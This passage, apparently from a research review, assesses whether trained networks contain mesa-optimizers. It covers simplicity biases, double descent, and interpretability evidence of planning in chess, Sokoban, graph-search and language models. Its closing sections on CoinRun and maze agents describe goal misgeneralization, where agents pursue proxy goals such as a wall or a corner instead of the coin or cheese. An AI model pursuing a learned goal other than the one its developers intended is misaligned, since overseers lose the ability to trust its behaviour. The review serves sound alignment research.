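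Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found almost exactly this balance in an ordinary network with seven yes-or-no inputs. They then weakened the bias by starting a certain type of network with much larger random parameters. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than average, but this was no longer enough to maintain the balance. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the altered network made many more mistakes on the other 64 when the correct function was simple. Because the researchers varied the bias itself, this is strong evidence that a bias toward simple functions helps networks generalize.

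These experiments, however, measured properties of a network's outputs, not the length of the algorithm inside it. For the digits, the measure of complexity was the share of test images that lay close to an image the network would label differently, which reflects how smooth the network's function is. A measure based only on outputs can't distinguish search from heuristics when both give the same answers. The tic-tac-toe table, rule list and minimax program can agree on every position, and then they compute the same function and have the same complexity by such a measure. Predicting which of them training would produce requires knowing how much of the parameter volume corresponds to each, which these experiments did not measure.

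### Double descent

In December 2019 Hubinger thought that a pattern called double descent further supported the compression argument. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had found that as a model grows, its error on new data falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. The second fall contradicted statisticians' long-held expectation that a model with too many parameters would overfit, meaning that it would fit chance patterns in the training data and then do badly on new data.

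Fitting a curve to ten points illustrates why this might happen. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can usually pass through all ten points in only one way, even if some of the points are wrong, and it may swing wildly between them. With a thousand adjustable numbers, many curves pass through the points, and the fitting method can produce a smoother one.

A team including Preetum Nakkiran then found double descent in several types of modern network, including transformers, on image classification and translation. They also found it when they trained one large network for longer. In one case, training on four and a half times as much data made the results worse, because the network could no longer fit all of it easily. The team wrote in *Deep double descent*, OpenAI's summary of this work, that gradient descent leads large networks to good solutions "for reasons we don’t yet understand."

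In *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, Hubinger called the double descent results strong evidence that training has a built-in bias toward simple and fast models. He thought this bias created incentives for mesa-optimization, "since optimizers are simple, compressed policies". On 18 December, writing as evhub (2019), he argued in *Inductive biases stick around* that the biases of training keep mattering as models and datasets grow, which some people doubted. His reason was that once a model fits its data exactly, any further improvement from making it larger has to come from those biases. If they amount roughly to a bias toward simplicity, then larger models that fit the same data are simpler than smaller ones.

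He meant that larger models would turn out to have lower "essential complexity" if somebody could measure it. He did not mean that they have fewer parameters, or even that a shorter program could reproduce them all, since the parameters contain a lot of noise.

Readers disputed nearly every step of this argument. One pointed out that developers normally stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, and that double descent then disappears. Hubinger agreed that this would remove the bump in the curve, but thought the result still helped to explain why bigger models are better. The reader replied that fit and built-in preferences probably both improve gradually as models grow, with no sharp change between regimes.

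Larger models seemed more complex to Shah, so he took the conclusion as a sign that something odd was going on with double descent. In an opinion drafted for the newsletter, the writer, almost certainly Shah, noted that most of the new results appeared only when the researchers had given 10 to 20% of the training examples random labels. The writer also objected that a preference for simplicity should operate throughout training, and so should also help models that can only just fit the data. A possible answer, also given in the draft, was that each training example rules out some ways of changing the parameters, so only a model with parameters to spare can still move toward something simpler. But this did not explain well why training for longer also produces double descent.

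Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have too few parameters to fit their training data exactly, in which case double descent would say little about them. This has been roughly true of large language models, which cannot predict every word of their training text. He added that the case for mesa-optimization should not depend on double descent anyway, because humans are in the same position and "should count as mesa optimizers". (He was evidently using the looser sense of the term.)

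A commenter named John Maxwell objected that people should stop using the word "simple" because they meant either smoothness or description length by it. A random walk, which moves up or down a little at each step according to a coin toss, is smooth but needs a long description, while a tall square wave, which jumps back and forth between two values, has a short description but is not smooth. The 2019 argument for mesa-optimizers is about description length, and Maxwell was not convinced that gradient descent favors short descriptions.

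He added that even if training finds compressible functions and mesa-optimizers are compressible, training may not find mesa-optimizers, just as seeing a cat is no reason to expect a dog, though both are mammals. He also doubted that a network would apply a general method in a very new situation just because somebody could in principle summarize its behavior as that method. But he expected description length to matter in the long run, because an advanced system would need to remove redundancy from its thinking to stay competitive.

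An exchange in the comments on the first post supports Maxwell's caution. A demonstration of double descent had fitted curves to points using Legendre polynomials as building blocks. A commenter replaced them with ordinary powers of x and found that a curve with 100,000 terms now looked worse than one with about 20. Nakkiran replied that the choice of building blocks changes which solution gradient descent tends to find, just as the choice of architecture does for a neural network. Training therefore favors solutions that a given design makes easy to express, whether or not a person would find them simple.

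*Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) later reached a similar conclusion about networks with random parameters. Each architecture favors functions of a particular complexity, which need not be low. Architectures with popular components such as ReLUs, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, happen to favor simple functions, and these often suit real data.

### What transformers learn readily

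Transformers do well at predicting language but have trouble with some tasks that a short program handles easily. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, measured how well the standard design suits different tasks. They made the fixed curves that determine how a transformer's units respond adjustable, tuned them for one task, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch. Tuning the curves should have helped very little if a standard transformer already had the right biases for the task.

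The modified networks did only a little better on language, and those improvements carried over from one body of text to another. They learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster. Most of these gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the modified designs did worse than a standard transformer. Teney and his co-authors concluded that algorithmic tasks need biases very different from those of transformers.

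Copying is the most informative of their tasks. A program can copy a sequence of any length with a short loop that reads a symbol, writes it down, and moves to the next. Standard transformers trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols failed completely on longer ones, so they had learned something other than this loop. A different way of encoding positions helped, and tuning the response curves helped further, but neither solved the problem.

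Parities give another test, since they separate description length from smoothness. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and multilayer perceptrons, a plainer type of network, on parities that depend on about half of their inputs. Going from ten inputs to twenty lengthens the description by only about ten bits, but it makes the function much harder to learn. One reason is that someone who has identified nine of the ten relevant inputs still can't predict the output better than chance.

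Paren found that transformers handled noisy data better than plainer networks but had trouble learning large parities, even when these predicted the answer perfectly and there was plenty of data. The plainer networks overfitted more easily but kept improving with more examples. In one comparison, Paren doubled a transformer's width and training steps and raised the number of training examples from 8,000 to 240,000, and the results got worse. The larger network saw each example about 21 times, compared with about 320 for the smaller one. It still did poorly on its training data, so the problem was slow learning rather than overfitting.

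The comparison between the two types of network is less controlled, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and Paren trained them with different settings. But *Trapped by simplicity*, published earlier in 2026, compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and also found a strong bias toward simplicity. It reports that transformers did better than LSTMs at learning parities of a few inputs from noisy data, but failed on noisy logical functions more generally. Experiments with modified training objectives traced the failure to the transformers' bias toward simple functions. The transformers had the most trouble with sensitive functions, whose output changes easily when the input does.

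These results fit a bias toward smoothness much better than a bias toward short programs. A very short program can compute the parity of many bits, but transformers have difficulty learning this function.

With the right data, training can still favor a general method over a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyzes a simplified task in which a certain symbol is followed by another, and the network must output the second when the first appears again. The general method is an induction head, a mechanism that finds the earlier occurrence of the first symbol and copies what came after it. The shortcut is to copy from a particular position. If a text mentions "Marta Ruiz" and the surname is always in the same position, both methods complete the next "Marta" correctly, but only the induction head still works when the surname moves.

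The analysis proves that the statistics of the training data determine which of these mechanisms gradient descent produces, with more diverse data favoring the induction head. This is a small-scale version of the effect Hubinger and his co-authors expected from varied tasks. But an induction head only looks up a symbol and copies it. It doesn't work out the consequences of several actions or rate them against a goal, so training that favors general methods doesn't necessarily favor search.

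### Loops in a network of fixed depth

A search program is short largely because it is a loop. The programmer writes one set of instructions for examining a candidate, and the computer repeats them as often as necessary. An ordinary network cannot do this in a single pass, because each layer has its own parameters and runs once. If a search needs 50 steps in sequence, training has to produce a separate set of parameters for each step.

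Suppose, with invented numbers, that one step of a search takes 1,000 parameters and that a set of rules for the same task takes 20,000. A loop can reuse the same parameters for every step, so the whole search needs little more than 1,000 and is far simpler than the rules. If the search is spread over 50 layers, each layer needs its own copy of the step, which brings the total to 50,000 and makes the search more complex than the rules. A transformer applies the same parameters to every word of its input in parallel, so this reuse doesn't let one step of a search build on the last.

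None of the measured biases favors a looping search rather than a set of rules in a network of fixed depth. Smoothness has no obvious connection with either. Parameter volume might favor search, but only if a search spread across the layers leaves more parameters free than the rules do. The logical formulas in the 2018 experiment come closest to measuring program length, but they have no loops. A network does nearly the same amount of computation whatever it has learned. The evidence doesn't show that training prefers rules either, and a search that needs only two or three steps might well be more compact.

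Looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, are different. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved that these networks can compute functions with shorter programs using smaller parameters. If the shortest program for a function takes K bits, the smallest total size of the parameters that can compute it grows in proportion to K / log₂ K. The proof assumes that the network stores each parameter with a fixed, limited precision. The result is close to the equivalence Bushnaq had hinted at.

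But Musat's theorem is about the best possible solution, which training may never reach. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior* makes this point about gradient descent in general, comparing it to a greedy search that takes whatever improvement is closest. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed a training objective that rewards short descriptions, and built by hand a transformer that solved an algorithmic task compactly. The objective favored this solution, but standard training methods starting from random parameters failed to find one like it.

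Language models that write out their reasoning are also looped, in a sense, so they need only one copy of a search procedure, which they can apply to one candidate after another as they write. This makes the compression argument more plausible for them than for the single-pass networks in most of these experiments, although some or all of the search would then happen in the written text.

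## Evidence of search inside trained networks

When Hubinger and colleagues defined the mesa-optimizer, nobody had an example of one. Both sides argued about what training should favor, and the measured biases of networks have not settled the question. Researchers can now also read and alter a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and have done so in networks that play games, do arithmetic and write verse. Under the strict definition, there are three things to look for: several candidates, an evaluation that decides among them, and an explicit objective.

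The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information, such as a future move, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although counting in twos takes no planning. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the activations and checking whether the behavior changes to match.

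### Chess without search at run time

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a transformer could play chess without a search program around it. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from a position and a proposed move. To play, the network scores every legal move, and a line of ordinary code picks the highest-scoring move.

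The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The researchers also held a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a program that builds on AlphaZero's design. They rated both programs with and without tree search:

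| Program | Plays the move the network suggests | Plays the move leading to the position it judges best | Uses tree search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The new transformer's tournament rating was 2299, while the version of Stockfish that had labeled its training data reached 2711. By the usual formula, the transformer should score about 9% against that version of Stockfish, given the 412-point gap.

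All of this fits Shah's 2019 predictions about chess, including that a larger network would play better. With 9 million parameters, the transformer's rating was only 2025. But ratings can't show what happens inside the network. A network that had learned its own tree search would also play well without a separate search program.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves for the chess engine Leela, without the engine's tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were the least likely to be solvable with simple rules.

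In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for h4 should affect that choice. The researchers ran the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the real one. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square of the third move had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square in each puzzle was, on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

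"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that one component of the network often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where the network uses it to choose a move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. A probe on the trained network identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

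These results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it, but they are not yet evidence of search. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. The researchers also chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so the results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves roughly equal probability. Disrupting the network's processing of the square used by one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely. One would expect this if the network weighs the two lines by their later consequences. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and, more weakly,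 the seventh, counting both players' moves. But the effects varied greatly with the pattern of squares involved and whether checkmate was near, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, Leela may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but chose a different move in its final output. The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles, since a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

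The later layers appeared to give too much weight to the opponent's threats. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered the activations to reduce that weight, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had solved before, so the original weighting is sometimes useful.

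Leela's training target does not explain the mistakes. The network learns to match the results of a tree search, and when the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. Leela's own evaluation of positions also favored the correct move in 97% of the puzzles. The strict definition requires the evaluation to determine what the system returns, but here a learned habit overrode the evaluation. This looks like the mixture of mechanisms that Shah expected, although it contains more look-ahead than his phrase "just heuristics" suggests.

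### How a Sokoban network plans

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well. The version that later researchers studied runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It reuses the same parameters each time, so it can run a loop. Training rewards the network for solving puzzles but gives it no model of the game and no search procedure.

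In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence its actions. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it and the direction from which the player would next enter it. The probes they relied on received only the 32 activations for a single square, but did far better than probes given the board itself.

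The readings form a map of arrows leading from boxes to targets. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some examples, the network first drew an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it reassigned a box to a different target. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the map became more accurate, and the network solved puzzles it would otherwise have failed.

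The researchers then changed the map by editing the network's activations. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern that their probes read as "never" to the activations along the short route, and the pattern for the long route's direction to those at its start. With this change in the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of trials, and in a second set of levels it pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%. In the examples shown, the rest of the map also changed to follow the new route, so the edit seems to have altered the whole plan and not just the next move.

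The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker, since it consisted of examples. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, filled in much of the mechanism by examining the parameters of a network with the same design. They found that many of its activations form grids the size of the board, each standing for one direction of movement. A high value on a square in the "right" grid means that a box there will go right. The network builds a plan as follows:

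1. It marks possible movements next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends these paths a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and turns only when it can't continue straight.
3. It puts negative values where a path meets a wall or another obstacle.
4. It spreads those negative values back along the path, which erases the last few steps and lets a different path develop.
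5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.
6. It reads the next move from the surviving path.

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The network at first represents both paths with similar strength. In the researchers' example, "down" was slightly stronger on the box's square and soon suppressed "right". When they cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a similar level, both paths remained active.

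Erasing the contents of the network's 59 path grids cut its puzzle-solving rate by 57.6%, while erasing those of 37 other grids cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path grids still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the number of grids does not explain the gap. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four more networks that they trained separately. An earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), found that the plan predicts actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

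The 2025 paper uses this network to answer "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The evidence is strong for the first two requirements, since the network holds several routes at the same time and competition between them determines the move. The objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path values to a value function, a measure of how good each action is, because targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones. But these same numbers make up the plan, and the paper identifies no total score for a complete route. Training also penalized the network 0.1 points for every step, yet the path values do not reflect a route's length. Short routes are usually chosen because they connect a box to its target first.

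Whether this network is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on what counts as "explicitly represented". The network qualifies if a goal can be part of the process that builds the plan, but a stricter definition might require a stored function that rates plans, and nobody has found one in it. Either way, the network weakens Shah's point about AlphaZero's perfect simulator, since it learned parts of a simulator from playing. But Sokoban's rules are very simple, and most real situations are much harder to simulate.

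### Arithmetic and Othello

Language models seem to do arithmetic differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Meta's Llama 3 8B, they traced most of the computation to about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers. They could describe 91% of these neurons as following simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and makes answers in that range slightly more likely.

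No single rule gives the answer, but the combined effect of many weak rules can. If one rule raises the probability of answers from 150 to 180 and another raises the probability of answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both, and further rules can single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that kind of rule applied to, and by less on other problems.

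The models' learned method for subtraction has no candidates in the relevant sense and no stored objective, but subtraction doesn't require either. The result counts more against the compression argument, because training produced thousands of overlapping rules even though a short general procedure for subtraction exists. However, these models read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to work digit by digit as people do, and the researchers warn that other models might use a different method.

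Nikankin and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello relied on many heuristics. Listing legal moves takes no look-ahead either, so neither study shows what training would produce for a task that needs planning.

### Finding a path through a graph

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses a task that requires search. A network receives a start, a goal and a list of one-way connections between points, and has to name the next point on a path to the goal. Many logic problems have this form. Suppose that if Alice is a mammal, she has fur and is warm-blooded. If she has fur, she sheds, and if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver. To prove that Alice can shiver if she is a mammal, one should first conclude that she is warm-blooded, but one has to look ahead to see that "she has fur" doesn't help.

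Small transformers learned this task only from suitable training data. In randomly generated graphs, the answer was usually one or two steps away, and networks trained on them did badly when it was farther. The researchers then generated graphs that required each amount of look-ahead equally often and gave shortcuts no advantage. A six-layer network trained on these graphs was almost perfect on graphs with up to 41 points.

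The network records which points can be reached from each point, for all points at once, rather than running a tree search. Each layer merges these records, so if point 1 leads to 3, and 3 leads to 5, the record for point 1 now includes 5. The distance covered can double with each layer, so a network of fixed depth can search a long way without a loop.

However, training became less reliable as the graphs grew. With eight layers, the share of successful training runs fell almost to zero. In a separate test, larger networks did not reliably need less training. Letting the network write out its steps made the task easier to learn, but the network still struggled with larger graphs.

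Later work suggests that the choice of training examples explains some of these failures. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler question of whether two points are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer it exactly when no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart, or 27 steps for three layers. The network learns the exact method from training examples within this limit, but examples beyond it teach a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. Ordinary transformers also learned the exact method when the researchers left out examples that were too hard. The kind of graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect results on grids but poor ones on sets of separate chains.

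*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that training on suitable written-out examples can produce a transformer that searches a graph. With k layers, the constructed transformer searches 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, or nine steps for six layers and 129 for ten.

These results partly support both sides. Hubinger and his co-authors were right that training can produce a general search when shortcuts fail, but this happens much less readily than their argument might suggest. Training on harder problems can push a network toward heuristics if the problems exceed what its layers can compute. The networks also have no goal of their own to represent, because the goal is part of each problem. This makes them closer to Wentworth's general-purpose search, which accepts any goal from a broad range, than to an agent with a fixed mesa-objective.

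### Planned words in language models

A language model writes one word at a time, but the words in a rhyming line have to lead up to the rhyme. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), representations of two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active before the model began this line. Hanna and Ameisen report that when the Anthropic team altered the planned word, the model changed both the ending and the words before it.

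So the model had at least two candidate rhymes and wrote its line to end with one of them. The published accounts of the experiment do not show that it worked out a line for each word and chose the better one. The first line could have activated both rhymes, and the model could have used the more strongly activated one.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, the models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" must first choose "an" over "a". Only the largest model did this consistently. Disabling its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and strengthening the same kind of features helped the middle-sized models that had failed to choose "an". When writing couplets, the larger models often found a rhyme, but even they seldom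 planned far ahead.

In these models, planning increased with size, whereas Shah had predicted that a larger chess network would probably contain less search. The two cases are not closely comparable, because choosing "an" to fit the word that follows takes very little planning.

Other studies disagree about how common the ability is, perhaps partly because researchers count different things as a plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open-weight models, the smallest with only 1 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activations makes the model switch to another rhyme. A probe can read the rhyme even at a place where replacing the activations does not change it.

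### Gradient descent on examples in the prompt

In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers can run an optimization algorithm on examples in their input, and called this mesa-optimization. Their main case was linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data.

Suppose a transformer is given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and must predict the number that goes with 4. The rule is to multiply by some number w. Gradient descent could start with w = 0 and adjust it to reduce the squared errors on the two examples. With a step size of 0.05, the first three steps change w to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, so the prediction for 4 goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5, approaching the correct answer of 12. A transformer could perform one such step in each layer or group of layers.

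This counts as optimization if gradient descent does, but it repeatedly improves one guess instead of comparing several. The objective, a small squared error, is also only implicit, because each step uses the errors to update w without the network having to calculate the total squared error.

Critics mostly object that this has little in common with the systems people worry about. Taufeeque and colleagues write that fitting a line "doesn't constitute agentic behavior". Jenner and colleagues note that this line of research uses simple tasks and models trained for the purpose, and that many of the studies rely on behavior instead of examining the mechanism. In Skalse's terms, the network would be solving an optimization problem without pushing the world in any direction. The result would still show that a transformer can learn to optimize during a single forward pass, which some skeptics had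 considered unlikely.

The table scores the networks against the strict definition.

| Network and task | Several candidates | Evaluation decides the output | Explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, chess puzzles | Probably, in some positions | Sometimes, but later layers can override it | Not found |
| Recurrent network, Sokoban | Yes, rival routes | Yes, through competition between paths | Disputed, since the goal is mixed into the plan |
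| Llama 3, arithmetic | No | No | No |
| Small transformers, graph search | Yes, every point at once | Yes, by whether a point leads to the goal | Supplied with each problem |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | Yes, two words | Not shown | Not found |
| Transformers, line fitting | One guess, repeatedly improved | Yes, by the size of the errors | Implicit in the update |

### Search in written reasoning

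Models that write out their reasoning can list options, follow each one's consequences and return to an earlier point, all in text that people can read. It remains uncertain whether the written search determines the answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested this with four-in-a-row, a game in which two players place pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board. They held a tournament among 27 language models and studied the 14 whose full reasoning was available. Another model, GPT-5, converted 9,696 reasoning traces into trees of the moves the players had considered.

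The models did search, and those that searched more tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B won more games and produced larger search trees at a higher reasoning setting. But the trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1 to 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research had estimated four to six for people playing the same game. Considering more first moves predicted success, and after the researchers controlled for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

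They then tested which parts of each tree best explained the model's move. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −10, while move B leads to a position worth 3 that drops only to 2. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, and a shortsighted player who scores only the position after the first move chooses A. For every language model they tested in this way, the shortsighted rule predicted moves better than the full tree did. When exactly one of the two rules was right, it was the shortsighted rule 1,236 times and the full tree 512 times. Experiments that removed selected paragraphs of the reasoning also indicated that choices depended mainly on the shallow parts.

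The first moves in the text are real candidates by the strict definition, since rules that used them predicted the models' choices better than a rule that ignored them. The models seem to use an evaluation to choose among these candidates, but it largely leaves out the consequences they have just written down. The instructions state the objective, which is to get four in a row. These results come from one game and from open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so newer models may make better use of what they write.

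## Evidence of a separable objective inside trained networks

The Sokoban network plans several routes at once, but nobody has found a goal stored in it separately from those plans. Other networks might contain such a goal, and researchers have looked for one in game-playing agents and language models.

For a trained network to have a separable objective, like the three scores in the minimax program for tic-tac-toe, it has to pass three tests:

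1. Researchers can locate the objective in particular activations or parameters.
2. Changing it redirects the network, which then pursues something else about as competently as before.
3. The change still works in situations that played no part in finding it.

An edit that only makes the network fail doesn't count, because damage to almost any part of a network can do that.

### Agents that run past the coin

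In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still pick up many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. That small difference might be only because the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

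More varied training largely fixed the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made a large difference. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the red-door thought experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow color rather than shape.

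They also built Barnett's maze of keys and chests, with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. A rule such as "move toward anything that looks like a key" explains this better than a goal of owning keys.

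To decide whether a policy is pursuing a goal at all, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that it takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · prior(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · prior(d)

The method compares how probable a policy's path is under two explanations. The first averages over possible rewards R that the policy might be pursuing, and the second averages over fixed policies d that it might be following without any goal. If the policy earns little reward in the new environment but its path is more probable under the first explanation, it has misgeneralized its goal. In a test in a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location was millions of times more probable under the first explanation. When the policy got stuck instead, the method gave only a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal.

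Like the intentional stance, this method classifies behavior without identifying the mechanism behind it. The agents were feedforward networks, like the one Barnett imagined, and a learned habit of moving right would produce the same runs through the level as a stored goal of reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. It does strongly support Mikulik's Mesa≠Base, the claim that a trained system's goal can differ from the goal used to select it.

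One of their experiments gives a reason to be careful when looking for stored objectives, because it shows that a system can contain a readable score for situations that does not match what its behavior pursues. Their training method uses an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The critic's estimate, an obvious place to look for an objective, was highest when the character was at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic scored highly, the character would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but it ran straight through in all 114 trials.

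None of these agents passes the first test, because nobody found a goal in the part of the agent that chose the moves. The researchers changed the agents' targets only by retraining them.

### The maze agent and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the agents that Langosco's team trained. The agent has 3.5 million parameters and learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

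The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The agent was less likely to go for cheese that was farther away.

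An efficient planner would have little reason to consider the straight-line distance to the cheese, since the agent can't walk through walls. Yet this distance seemed to matter even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, though they were less sure of its influence. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it.

To find where the network represents the cheese, the researchers examined the activations of a layer about halfway through the network. That layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the high values appeared where the cheese was.

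They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but also some other information.

The researchers could also steer the agent by setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations in that layer, to 5.5. This often sent the agent past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. They measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the shortest route to the chosen square. For example, a two-step route with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36, or 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

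Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. The edits also worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the route to the top right corner. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.
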